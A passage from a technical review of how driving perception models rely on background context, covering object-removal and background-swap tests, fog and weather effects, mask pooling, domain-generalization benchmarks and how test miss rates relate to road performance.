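A segmentation model has to label every pixel, so it can't leave an object out the way a detector can. If it fails to recognise a pedestrian, it labels the pedestrian's pixels as something else, such as "building". The road is also one of its classes, so other objects become context for the road.

Shetty and colleagues erased one object at a time from images in ADE20k, a general collection of labelled scenes, filled the hole, and counted how often the IoU of another class changed by more than a set amount. Removing cars changed the IoU this much for road in 21% of cases and for sidewalk in 22%. The count includes both increases and decreases, so it measures sensitivity rather than harm. Most other pairs of classes showed little effect, which suggests that the filling did not cause the changes, since poor filling should have affected all classes.

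Some of these dependencies are reasonable. Removing a plant affected how the model labelled the pot in 50% of cases, and the model often relabelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot resembles. The model's dependence on cars to recognize roads is harder to defend, because a road without cars still looks like a road.

Training on images with objects removed lowered the two rates to 9% for road and 14% for sidewalk. On real photographs without cars, IoU rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for road and from 0.40 to 0.46 for sidewalk. On photographs with cars, IoU stayed at 0.86 for road and fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for sidewalk. When Shetty and colleagues picked the objects to remove at random, they often erased very large ones, and the model's mean IoU over all classes fell from 0.377 to 0.320, but favouring smaller objects avoided this loss.

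Another test used only the car, road and sidewalk classes. A model trained on all the images had a mean IoU of 0.67 on photographs that contained just one of these classes. Without such photographs in the training data, this fell to 0.52, and adding images with objects removed brought it back to 0.65. Some of the fall may be due to having a third fewer training images, but the recovery suggests that edited images can partly replace real photographs of unusual scenes.

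#### Which parts of a street scene support a label

Removing an object shows that it matters, but testing every object in every image this way is slow. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, search for the smallest part of the context that the model needs. They keep the object, blank out everything else, and then restore as little as possible until the model is as confident in its label as before. In symbols, they look for the map M that minimises

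λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁

Here M runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (restored) across the image, R marks the object's pixels, f(x) is the model's confidence in the label on the original image, and f(x_M) is its confidence on the partly restored one. The first term penalises restoring context, the second penalises losing confidence inside the object, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. If the object is recognisable alone, M restores no context.

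To check their method, Hoyer and colleagues trained models on images of digits in which one digit always appeared with a particular texture in either the top or the bottom half. More than 90% of the context their method picked out was in the correct half. Three gradient-based methods did little better than chance.

They then applied it to a segmentation model on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. These are the shares of the important context that fell on four classes:

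| True object | Model's label | Road | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 17% | 22% | 3% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 13% | 10% | 1% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 12% | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 9% | 18% | 2% | 13% |
| Car | Car | 39% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Car | Motorcycle | 7% | 6% | 22% | 7% |

The bicycle is a sensible cue for "rider" because it distinguishes a rider from a pedestrian. It can also mislead the model, and it made up a much larger share of the important context when the model mistook a pedestrian for a rider. In one case, the model labelled the upper body of a pedestrian with a stroller as a rider, and the important context included the stroller's handles, which look a little like handlebars.

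For cars, road was by far the most important context. This agrees with Son and colleagues' road-removal experiment on the same dataset, although that experiment tested a detector. But the shares depend partly on what is near the object. When the model labels a rider as a person, the bicycle may be mostly hidden, so a low share for "bicycle" doesn't prove that the model ignored a visible one. The blanked-out images are also unnatural, as in other masking tests.

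Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, examine the network's internal computation instead. They divide the model's score for an object among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to each neuron's contribution, then repeat this layer by layer until they reach the pixels. For example, a neuron that supplied 30% of the input to a neuron in the next layer receives 30% of that neuron's share.

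Following one internal feature at a time produces a separate heatmap for each. The part of a heatmap outside the object's outline shows how much the feature responds to the background. In one example, a feature that responds to vertical bars helped the model label a horse. The bars were part of a hurdle in front of the horse. Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to several networks, including a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes.

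### A detector that mostly ignored the background

Some detectors do not depend heavily on the background. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues' seal detector no longer detected the seals in only 6.4% of composites, and its average confidence fell by 0.03.

One reason may be its training data, which consisted of 1,897 drone photographs of a single bay in Alaska. If the ice and water around the seals also fill most of the rest of the photographs, they give almost no clue to where a seal is. The background term in the log-odds sum would then be close to zero, and the detector would gain little by learning to use it. Driving datasets have some of this protection because they contain plenty of empty road, but they also contain large areas of sky and building where cars almost never appear.

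The figure is also low partly because of how Aghakishiyeva and colleagues chose the photographs. They used only the 44 of 76 test photographs in which the detector had found a seal with a confidence of at least 0.40, which left out the hardest cases. On some new backgrounds, the detector also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals. If the count recorded only whether any detection remained, a false detection could have hidden the fact that the detector missed the real seal.

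The seal detector missed none of the chosen photographs at the start, so the percentage rise in its misses is undefined and can't be compared with other results. The share of objects lost is easier to compare. The seal detector lost 6.4%, which is within the 3.6 to 22.5% of candidates that the COCO detectors lost, although the COCO tests weren't limited to objects the detectors had already found.

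### What a driving test should report

A test of a driving detector should report how many objects the detector misses before and after the background swap, out of how many tested, at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses. It should also report false alarms, because a detector can miss fewer objects just by producing more boxes. AP is still useful for comparison with other work, but it can't replace these counts.

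Results should be reported separately for each class, distance and type of background. Distance matters because it determines an object's size in the image. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian is 70 pixels tall at 25 metres and 35 pixels tall at 50 metres. COCO classes an object as small if its box covers less than 32 × 32 pixels, so a pedestrian whose box is 40% as wide as it is high counts as small beyond about 35 metres. When Zlotnikov and colleagues put noise behind the objects, the detectors lost candidates for 22.0% of small objects and 8.4% of objects overall, so an average over all distances could hide a larger loss among distant objects.

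Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Because the same object appears on both backgrounds, the tester can compare the results object by object. Suppose a test includes 400 pedestrians at 30 to 50 metres, pasted first onto a usual background and then onto an unusual one:

| | Found on the unusual background | Missed on the unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the usual background | 332 | 36 |
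| Missed on the usual background | 8 | 24 |

Misses rise from 32 to 60, or from 8% to 15%. Only the 36 lost pedestrians and the 8 gained ones contribute to the change. Writing b for the lost, c for the gained and n for the total, the change is (b − c)/n = 7.0 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.6 points

The 95% interval for the increase in the miss rate runs from 3.8 to 10.2 percentage points. With two separate groups of 400 pedestrians, the same miss rates would give a wider interval, from 2.6 to 11.4 points. Reporting the result only as "misses rose by 88%" omits how common misses are and how certain the change is.

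These calculations assume that the 400 results are independent. Pasting one pedestrian onto 30 backgrounds doesn't produce 30 independent results, because a pedestrian who is hard to see on one background will probably be hard to see on most of the others. Zlotnikov and colleagues count 4,952 objects on 30 backgrounds as 148,560 separate observations, which could make their intervals up to 5.5 times too narrow (the square root of 30). They also assume that the standard deviation of the miss count is no larger than its mean and call this conservative. But if a detector misses 10% of objects, the standard deviation is three times the mean. Resampling whole objects, each with all its backgrounds, avoids both problems.

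Results from small groups can still be misleading. The seal detector's 31.8% loss on beaches, for example, is based on only 44 composites, and its 95% interval runs from about 20% to 47%. A table with 5 classes, 4 distances and 6 backgrounds has 120 cells, and about 6 would show a "significant" change by chance even if the background had no effect. A tester should therefore decide in advance which combinations matter most, such as pedestrians on an unlit motorway shoulder, and collect enough objects for those.

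## How weather, light and road surface change the evidence

Weather and light change how visible both the object and its surroundings are, usually by different amounts, whereas a background swap leaves the object about as visible as before. In fog, a car 50 metres away may be hard to make out while the road just ahead of the camera is still easy to see, so a detector that barely relied on the road on a clear day may depend on it. Snow can have the opposite effect, hiding the road while the car stays visible.

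### What each condition does to object and background

| Condition | Object's pixels | Background's pixels | Association between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Lose contrast with distance and turn grey | Near road stays fairly clear, distant trees and buildings vanish | The road cue outlasts cues behind the object |
| Rain | Drops and streaks blur the outline | The road darkens, and vehicles throw up spray | Mostly survives, with spray as a new cue |
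| Snow | Flakes hide parts, and snow settles on top | White ground hides road, kerb and verge | Weakens, because road and field look alike |
| Darkness | Unlit bodies fade, lamps stand out | Only lit patches of road remain | Shifts from asphalt to lamps and pools of light |
| Low sun | Glare hides the object or leaves a silhouette | The road shines, and shadows lengthen | Object and road change together |
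| Wet road | Nearly unchanged | The road mirrors lamps and vehicles | Part of the object's appearance moves into the background |
| Worn or covered markings | Unchanged | Lane lines and crossings disappear | The cue fails although the object looks the same |

Worn road markings come close to a natural background-substitution test. A pedestrian on a crossing looks the same after traffic has worn the stripes away, so if a detector then misses her, it was probably relying on the stripes. Failures at night are much harder to interpret. A car's lamps become its most visible part, and a detector trained on daytime images may miss the car against any background because it never learned what a lit car looks like.

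Weather also changes how often objects and backgrounds occur together. If snow keeps most cyclists at home, a street is less likely to have cyclists on it in January, however sharp the image. A detector trained on summer images still relies on how often cyclists and streets appeared together in summer.

### A model of fog

The usual formula for fog treats each pixel as a mixture of the surface's own light and the light of the fog:

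I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the surface's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the surface's own light that reaches the camera. Two surfaces at the same distance have the same fog term, A(1 − t), which cancels when we subtract their brightnesses, so the fog multiplies the contrast between them by t.

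With β = 0.02 per metre, a car at 50 metres keeps exp(−1) = 37% of its contrast, and the road at 10 metres keeps exp(−0.2) = 82%. At about 150 metres, contrast falls to 5%, a common limit for visibility.

In fog that leaves a car 50 metres away with 37% of its contrast, the asphalt under the car also keeps 37%, because it is at the same distance. The road can remain a visible cue after the car fades only because it continues towards the camera. Trees 100 metres away keep 14%, so fog hides the cues behind a car before it hides the car.

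The sum of log-odds from the first section shows what this can do to a detector. Suppose that a clear view of the car adds 4 to the log-odds, a usual background adds 1, an unusual one subtracts 1, and the prior is zero. If the foreground term shrinks in proportion to contrast, it falls to 4 × 0.37 = 1.48 in the fog:

| Situation | Foreground | Usual background | Unusual background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
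| Clear air | +4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 points |
| Fog weakens only the car | +1.48 | 92.3% | 61.8% | 30 points |
| Fog weakens car and background equally | +1.48 | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11 points |
| Snow hides the road but not the car | +4 | 98.2% | 98.2% | None |

In clear air, the background hardly affects whether a car is detected. When fog weakens only the evidence from the car, the same background evidence determines whether a detector with a threshold of 0.7 reports it. Even when fog weakens both equally, the background makes more difference than in clear air, because the car no longer provides more evidence than the detector needs.

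The model behind these numbers adds foreground and background evidence as if they were independent. It also assumes that the near road is a full-strength cue for an object much farther away, and that evidence is proportional to contrast. If random camera noise were the main limitation, evidence would shrink with the square of contrast, and the foreground term would be only 0.54. The car would then score 82% on the usual background and 39% on the unusual one.

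Snow reverses the effect because it covers the road while a nearby car stays visible. A detector that has never seen snow might still treat white ground as an unusual background, which would bring the car back to 95.3%. A car's lights can also reverse the effect at night, since they may make the car easier to see than the road around it. Raindrops on the lower half of a lens, where most of the road appears, can do the same.

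A model can still reasonably use the road as evidence of a car in fog, as long as cars are as strongly correlated with roads in fog as in sunshine.

### Random backgrounds in fog and rain

Son and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of driving images taken in several kinds of weather, which allows a rough check of the model. They cut out the road users and pasted them onto images from a collection of 20,000 scenes without prominent objects, and repeated this six times with different backgrounds.

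The table gives mAP@50 for two of the four detectors. One is an ordinary detector that uses a ResNet-50 network. The other, ALDI++, has the same basic design, but its training also adapts it to foggy images. For the first four rows, both detectors were trained on Cityscapes. For the rest, they were trained on the clear version of Virtual KITTI, a synthetic copy of scenes from the German street dataset KITTI.

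| Test images | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, random backgrounds | ALDI++, original | ALDI++, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 67.6 | 44.5 | 70.1 | 48.0 |
| Cityscapes, foggy | 57.1 | 34.6 | 67.5 | 43.2 |
| Cityscapes, rainy | 58.7 | 29.1 | 69.8 | 38.2 |
| KITTI | 46.3 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 34.0 |
| Virtual KITTI, fog | 61.1 | 38.7 | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| Virtual KITTI, rain | 71.7 | 58.4 | 78.4 | 59.8 |
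| Virtual KITTI, overcast | 75.1 | 60.0 | 78.6 | 64.4 |

If fog makes detectors depend more on the background, random backgrounds should do more damage in fog. With random backgrounds on Cityscapes, the ordinary detector lost 23 points in clear weather, 22 or 23 in fog and 30 in rain. On Virtual KITTI, it lost 22 points in fog and 13 to 18 in the other weather versions. The prediction holds for Cityscapes rain and Virtual KITTI fog, but not for Cityscapes fog.

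Son and colleagues repeated the test in their second paper, on a remedy called mask pooling, and the effect of weather was clearer. The ordinary detector lost 22 points on Cityscapes in clear weather, 27 in fog and 30 in rain. On Virtual KITTI, it lost 15 points in clear weather and 24 in fog.

However, the extra misses may have a simpler explanation. The pasted backgrounds have no added fog, so the composites show a washed-out car in front of a sharp scene. No real photograph looks like that, and the mismatch alone could cause the misses. Adding fog to the new background before pasting would remove the mismatch. The tests also lack the repasting control described earlier, so an unknown part of every loss comes from cutting and blending.

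The choice of background also greatly affects the score. When Son and colleagues put one random image behind every object in clear Cityscapes, the ordinary detector's mAP averaged 47.6, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over five choices of image. On KITTI, its score with random backgrounds was 41.4 in the first paper and 31.3 in the second, a gap of 10.1 points, which is larger than most of the differences between kinds of weather.

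Adapting the detector to fog with ALDI++ reduced the fog penalty from 10.5 points to 2.6. With random backgrounds, ALDI++ still lost 24 points in fog, slightly more than the ordinary detector. A detector can therefore score well in fog and still depend on the usual backgrounds. Son and colleagues suspect that adaptation teaches the detector the new domain's backgrounds along with its objects. Their best evidence came from KITTI, where ALDI++ lost 14 points and the ordinary detector lost 5, but the gap was smaller in the second paper, with losses of 16 and 13.

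The other two detectors also lost accuracy. YOLOv11 fell from 59.6 to 32.8 on clear Cityscapes and from 44.5 to 15.7 in fog. The detector built on EfficientNet, a smaller network, fell from 20.6 to 9.0 points in fog. Its starting score was too low to show whether fog increases reliance on the background.

### Suppressing the background inside the network

Son and colleagues also ran their suppression test on images in each kind of weather. The test blanks out one class of background inside the network. Cityscapes has 8 object classes and 11 background classes, which make 88 object-background pairs. They counted the pairs for which suppression removed at least 8% of correct detections and the change was statistically significant.

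| Test images | Number of images | Pairs, ordinary detector | Pairs, ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Cityscapes validation, clear | 500 | 7 | 17 |
| Cityscapes validation, rainy | 1,188 | 15 | 21 |
| Cityscapes validation, foggy | 1,500 | 13 | 20 |
| Cityscapes training, clear | 2,950 | 14 | 18 |

The ordinary detector has nearly twice as many significant pairs on the foggy validation images as on the clear ones. This is weaker support for the fog model than it seems, because the foggy set has three times as many images, and a larger test finds more significant pairs even if the true effects are the same. The clear training set, which is larger still, has about as many significant pairs as the foggy set. Virtual KITTI renders the same scenes in each kind of weather, so test size should matter less there, and its counts don't rise in fog. Of its 30 pairs, 8 were significant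 for the ordinary detector in clear weather and 7 in fog.

A related experiment supports the model better. Son and colleagues took objects that the detector had found with high confidence and kept all of their activations, but only a small part of the background, chosen with a saliency map. They then added more of the background in steps. On clear Virtual KITTI images, the ordinary detector lost 57% of objects with the smallest background region and 8% two steps later. In fog, it lost 75% and 37%, so it needed more of the background to detect objects.

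The results for the other two detectors in this experiment match only in part. With the smallest region, ALDI++ lost 33% of objects in clear weather and 42% in fog, while the EfficientNet detector lost 71% and 92%. With the region two steps larger, ALDI++ lost 3% in clear weather and 5% in fog, while the EfficientNet detector lost slightly fewer objects in fog than in clear weather. On Cityscapes, fog raised the losses with the smallest region by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

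#### Whether suppression shows a cause

Son and colleagues describe these experiments as interventions and conclude that a learned association between object and background causes detections to succeed or fail. Detections disappeared when the researchers changed the background activations, which shows that those activations affect the output, but it is less certain that a learned association is responsible.

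Zeroing every activation over a whole road creates a state that never occurred in training. Individual channels in a ResNet are often zero, which roughly means that a feature is absent, but here all channels are zero at once, with a sharp border along the car's outline. Later layers combine neighbouring positions, so they mix the car's features with the zeros beside it. A network with no preference for cars on roads could still fail on such an input. The largest losses came when nearly all of the background was removed, which is also when the input was least natural.

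A better control would replace the road's activations with those of a different road, which keeps the input natural and the association intact. If detections still disappear, the replacement procedure is the cause. Any further detections lost when grass activations are used instead would measure reliance on road in particular. Leaving a margin of untouched activations around each object would protect its outline.

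The fog comparison has the same problem. Fog leaves less visible evidence of a car, so any disturbance, including an artificial one, will push more cars in fog below the threshold. Starting with confident detections reduces the difference but may not remove it.

Son and colleagues also propose a score for comparing domains, which they call the domain association gradient. It divides the share of lost detections by the distance between object and background features:

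gradient = drop rate / (f2b + b2f − f2f − b2b)

Each term in the denominator is a maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two sets of features are. The letters identify the sets, so f2b compares foreground features with background features. According to the method section, the gradient should be higher in the training domain than in the new one, but according to the results section it should be lower, and lower values count as confirmation. In the shift from clear to foggy Cityscapes, the training domain had the lower value in all 11 pairs for the ordinary detector and all 15 for ALDI++.

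That consistency probably reflects a real effect, but it can't confirm the hypothesis, because the paper states it in opposite directions in two places. Fog also makes cars and their surroundings look more alike. If it makes their features more alike too, the denominator shrinks and the gradient rises even when the detector doesn't rely on the background any more than before.

### Mask pooling

As a remedy, Son and colleagues propose changing pooling, the step in which a network summarises a small window of values as a single number. Ordinary max pooling keeps the largest value in the window, whether it comes from the car or from the road beside it. Their method, mask pooling, uses an outline of the objects to keep the two apart. If at least half of the window belongs to an object, it averages the object's values; otherwise it averages the background's.

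A 3 × 3 window on the edge of a car might contain five car values that average 0.4 and four road values, the largest of which is also the largest in the window at 0.9. Max pooling outputs the road value of 0.9, while mask pooling outputs 0.4, the average of the car values. Mask pooling therefore keeps the road out of the car's features at this step, although later layers can still mix them.

The results look impressive:

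| Test images | Ordinary | With mask pooling | ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 65.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Cityscapes, foggy | 53.8 | 63.4 | 67.6 |
| Cityscapes, rainy | 56.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
| KITTI | 44.7 | 59.8 | 48.0 |
| Cityscapes, clear, random backgrounds | 43.1 | 59.8 | 50.7 |
| Cityscapes, foggy, random backgrounds | 26.3 | 41.7 | 38.4 |

However, the mask-pooling detector receives the true object outlines during testing as well as training. The outlines show where every object is, though not its class, and locating objects is a large part of a detector's task. Some, perhaps most, of the gain may come from these outlines.

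Small errors in the outlines also erase the advantage. With outlines about 10% too large, mAP on clear Cityscapes fell from 73.6 to 65.6, the same as without mask pooling. It fell to 64.0 with outlines 10% too small and to 49.0 with outlines 20% too small. A vehicle would have to estimate the outlines itself, and its errors would probably be largest in fog and darkness. Training with imperfect outlines might make the method more tolerant of these errors, but the paper doesn't test this.

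Separating objects from the background did not help every class. A score that combines precision and recall fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for bicycles and from 0.66 to 0.60 for motorcycles. Son and colleagues suggest that some classes may depend more on context. Bicycles may also be harder to separate cleanly because the background shows through the large gaps in their frames.

### Real bad weather in the same places

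*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, explains that the foggy and rainy versions of Cityscapes are clear photographs with artificial fog or rain added. Artificial fog usually comes from a formula like the one above, so results on these images that agree with the formula provide little evidence about real fog.

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 1,000 images each of real fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night, in Switzerland. They drove each route again by day in clear weather and used GPS to match every image with one from nearly the same viewpoint. In a matched pair, the weather or light changes while the buildings, trees and road layout stay the same, whereas a background swap changes those surroundings.

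The paired images show the same place but different cars and pedestrians, because they were taken on separate drives. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. The windscreen may therefore account for part of any difference between the rainy and clear images.

Annotators took unusual care over the labels, spending an average of 3.3 hours on each image. They first labelled only what they could identify for certain in the bad-weather image. They then used the clear image and the original video to fill in the rest, and recorded which pixels they had labelled this way.

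Those records would allow a direct test of the fog model's main assumption. If the road stays visible longer than cars do in fog, annotators should need help with a smaller share of road pixels than of car pixels at the same distance or beyond. In snow, the reverse should hold. The published results don't include this comparison, but the dataset contains everything needed for it except the distances.

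Sakaridis and colleagues report the accuracy of a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes and tested on all four conditions together. Its mean IoU was 38.0%. IoU reached 71.9% for road and 71.2% for cars, but only 26.2% for sidewalk, 44.2% for sky and 43.1% for people. The background as a whole is clearly not a robust cue, since accuracy held up well for road but not for sky, which is usually an easy class. The figures combine snow with fog and night, so they can't show which condition lowered accuracy.

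Ordinary IoU also rewards guessing from context. If the lower part of a night image is completely black, a model that labels it "road" will usually be right even though no road is visible. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore add a score that favours low confidence in regions that people couldn't identify. Low confidence there is more useful to a planner, because an area confidently labelled "road" could contain a pedestrian in dark clothes.

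Four methods of adapting the model to the new conditions without labels made it worse, scoring between 32.7% and 37.7%, compared with 38.0% for the unadapted model. The best-known exception, FDA, reached 45.7%. These methods are older than *ACDC*, but their results show that exposure to bad-weather images doesn't automatically help.

### From clear days to rain and night

Detection researchers mostly use a different benchmark, in which a detector trains on clear daytime images and then faces four conditions it hasn't trained on. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection*, used it to test a method that discourages attention to the background. *GIFT* (2026) reports the newest results, for a detector built on the large pretrained encoder DINOv2. All the figures below are mAP@50 for detectors of the Faster R-CNN type:

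| Condition | Test images | Plain Faster R-CNN | Liu and colleagues | *GIFT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,313 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 73.9 |
| Clear night | 26,158 | 35.8 | 40.8 | 61.7 |
| Fog by day | 3,775 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 54.9 |
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | 28.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 47.1 |

Of the four unfamiliar conditions, only clear night consists entirely of real recordings. The dusk rain is rendered, the night rain is synthetic, and the fog set mixes real and artificial images, according to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026). The fog images also come from other datasets, with different cameras and image styles, while the rain images share their source with the training data. This may be why *GIFT* does worse in daytime fog than in rain at dusk.

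*FOUND* (2025), another detection method tested on this benchmark, oversimplifies the change from clear day to clear night by treating it as a change of illumination only. Traffic differs at night, and lamps replace painted surfaces as the visible parts of cars. *FOUND* also calls rainy night the hardest condition because rain adds its own disturbances to the darkness, and every detector in the table did worst there.

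From clear day to rainy night, plain Faster R-CNN's AP fell proportionally less for cars (69.8 to 28.8) than for people (50.6 to 8.9) or bicycles (45.9 to 7.7). Cars are larger and have lamps, which could explain the difference without any effect of the background.

There is some evidence that the background affects how detectors perform when weather and light change. Liu and colleagues show attention maps from rainy dusk scenes in which plain Faster R-CNN attends to irrelevant background, while their own detector focuses more on the objects. In training, they change the appearance of objects and backgrounds separately and penalise the detector if its attention moves. The altered images alone raised mAP to 60.4 on clear days, 38.6 on clear nights and 36.1 in fog. Adding the penalties on attention and object features lowered the clear-day score to 58.6 but raised the clear-night score to 40.8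 and the fog score to 39.6.

We would expect this pattern if the detector had been using cues that were reliable on clear days but not in other conditions. Some of those cues may be features of the object itself. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) gives the example of detectors that mistake white things for trucks. Fog makes everything paler, and plain Faster R-CNN's score fell most for trucks in fog, from 64.0 to 26.7. But the fog images come from other datasets, whose trucks may look different.

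### What pretrained encoders add

Most of the improvement in *GIFT* comes from the DINOv2 encoder and a newer type of detector. Plain Faster R-CNN averaged 27.9 over the four unfamiliar conditions. DINOv2 with the newer detector averaged 54.1, even when the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only the detector. The full method raised this to 59.4.

*GIFT* is based on the idea that ordinary fine-tuning on clear images damages what the encoder has already learned, so it adjusts the encoder's weights mainly by rotating them. The rotation is a product of reflections H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a learned vector of length one. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, and therefore the relations between the weights. A further step rescales individual channels, which improves the fit to the task but preserves those relations less well. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method without this constraint,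 averaged 54.9.

DINOv2 learned from a very large image collection that presumably includes fog, snow and darkness, so only the last stage of training lacked these conditions. The paper also says the researchers fixed all settings in advance without target data, but elsewhere it explains two defaults by how well they worked on the four test conditions. This probably inflates the result only slightly, since performance levelled off over a range of settings.

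Better scores in bad weather also don't mean that a model relies less on the background. On the ImageNet-9 test described earlier, DINOv2 had a larger background gap than ordinary networks with modern training. ALDI++ scored well in fog, but its scores fell sharply on random backgrounds. Nobody has published a test for *GIFT* that places the same road users on usual and unusual backgrounds in each kind of weather. *GIFT* does show a detector with an unchanged DINOv2 encoder falsely detecting people in fog and at night.

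### Language models that answer without seeing

Some driving systems use vision-language models, which take images and answer questions in words, for example about what another vehicle will do next. When visual evidence is poor, these models may rely on the prior rather than on the background. The prior is the first term in the log-odds, and it remains when fog or darkness has removed the other terms.

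*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench to test for this. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs on perception, prediction, planning and explanation. Models answer in 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and text with no image. The text-only setting is the important control because any accuracy that remains there can't come from the images.

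*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) describes DriveBench as showing that models often give plausible answers with no visual basis. In one set of multiple-choice questions about behaviour, the right answer is "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gave this answer would get that same score on clear images, in dense fog and with the camera switched off.

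Suppose a model scores 82% on clear images and 79% in fog, and could score 78.6% without using the image at all. Fog lowers its accuracy by only 3 points, or less than 4%, but its advantage over that baseline falls from 3.4 points to 0.4, a loss of nearly 90%. Calculating accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaging, so that turning counts as much as going straight, would expose the same failure. Driving detectors need a similar baseline in bad weather, such as the number of cars a detector still reports after the tester has erased them all from the image.

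## Whether a test score predicts performance on the road

A background-substitution test measures the miss rate on a set of composite images. A vehicle encounters a different mixture of objects, backgrounds and weather, so its miss rate on the road may be higher or lower. How well the test result predicts performance on the road depends on which situations the test covers and how often the vehicle encounters each of them.

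### The miss rate on the road as a weighted average

Let w be a condition, such as clear air or fog, and b a type of background. Of all the objects a vehicle meets, p(w) is the share it meets in condition w, and p(b | w) is the share of those that stand against background b. If the detector misses a share m(b, w) of the objects in that situation, its overall miss rate is

R = Σ p(w) Σ p(b | w) m(b, w)

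with the outer sum over conditions and the inner one over backgrounds.

A substitution test in clear weather estimates m for clear weather only, and uses composites to do it. It provides no estimate of m in fog, rain or darkness, and none of the weights p(w) and p(b | w). The missing parts can reverse the ranking of two detectors, as these invented miss rates show:

| Situation | Detector A | Detector B |
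|---|---|---|
| Clear air, familiar background | 2% | 3% |
| Clear air, unfamiliar background | 6% | 9% |
| Fog, familiar background | 15% | 12% |
| Fog, unfamiliar background | 60% | 20% |

In clear air, A misses fewer objects than B on both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds, and its miss rate differs less between the two, by 4 percentage points compared with 6 for B. If every frame contains one object and 10% of frames have an unfamiliar background in either weather, A misses 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4% of objects in clear air and B misses 3.6%. In fog, A misses 19.5% and B misses 12.8%.

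If 10% of the frames are foggy, A misses 4.1% of all objects and B misses 4.5%. If 20% are foggy, A misses 5.8% and B misses 5.4%. The ranking reverses at about 15% fog, where both miss 5.0%. Even a perfect clear-weather test would not detect this reversal. At 20% fog, A's misses on unfamiliar backgrounds in clear air account for only 0.48 points of its 5.8% overall miss rate.

Only 0.1% of BDD100K's images show fog, far below a 15% share, so A would be the better choice for roads like those. But 40% of the images show night. If the table's fog rates applied to night instead, A would miss 9.2% of objects on those roads and B would miss 7.3%.

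The weights have to be shares of objects rather than frames, because R is a share of objects. If fog reduced traffic by more than a third, as night did in the *DrivIng* recordings, the 20% of frames with fog would contain only 13% of the objects, and A would be ahead again. The mix of backgrounds can also change with the weather. If fog is more common on rural roads and 20% of the objects in fog have unfamiliar backgrounds, the ranking changes when about 10% of objects are in fog, instead of 15%.

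Backgrounds may also differ more from place to place than objects do. Son and colleagues plotted a detector's internal features for cars and for backgrounds in two dimensions. Between Cityscapes and its artificially foggy version, the car features stayed together while the background features began to separate. Between Cityscapes and KITTI, the car features lay side by side, but the background features lay far apart. Such plots distort distances, so they are evidence that backgrounds differ more, but not of how much more. They still suggest that a test with backgrounds from one city may cover little of what a vehicle meets in another.

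R counts every miss equally, whether the object is a distant parked car or a pedestrian in the lane. It also measures only the camera's detector, so it doesn't account for missed objects that tracking, radar or lidar might recover.

### Do robustness tests agree with each other?

Measuring every m(b, w) on real roads would be expensive. Testing would cost much less if detectors that did well on one robustness test reliably did well on the others, and there is some evidence on whether they do.

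Zlotnikov and colleagues compared their *ContextShift* results with results on COCO-O, a benchmark that shows COCO's classes in paintings, cartoons, sketches and other unusual forms. The five detectors lost almost the same share of mAP on COCO-O, between 49.6% and 50.8%, but their misses rose by 23.5% to 71.8% when the surroundings changed.

The five detectors have nearly the same COCO-O scores, but their *ContextShift* scores differ clearly. Nobody has compared either score with road data, so this doesn't show that *ContextShift* better predicts performance on the road. The COCO-O scores are also too close together to show whether the two tests are correlated. Adding detectors with much higher or lower COCO-O scores might reveal a strong correlation or none.

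Detectors can also rank differently on two scores from the same test. Across the five detectors in the main *ContextShift* test, the rank correlation between loss of AP and rise in misses is −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few detectors. A developer who cared more about loss of AP would choose a different detector from one who cared more about the rise in misses.

### Accuracy on the line

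There is far more data on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested each of more than 3,000 models on images like its training data and on images from a different source. In most cases, a model's accuracy on the first set predicted its accuracy on the second almost perfectly. When the second set was a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models.

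The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve and so stretches differences near 100%. On this scale, 90% becomes 1.28 and 80% becomes 0.84. If a change of dataset lowers every model's transformed score by 0.44, a model that scored 90% will drop to 80%, and one that scored 98% will drop to 94.7%.

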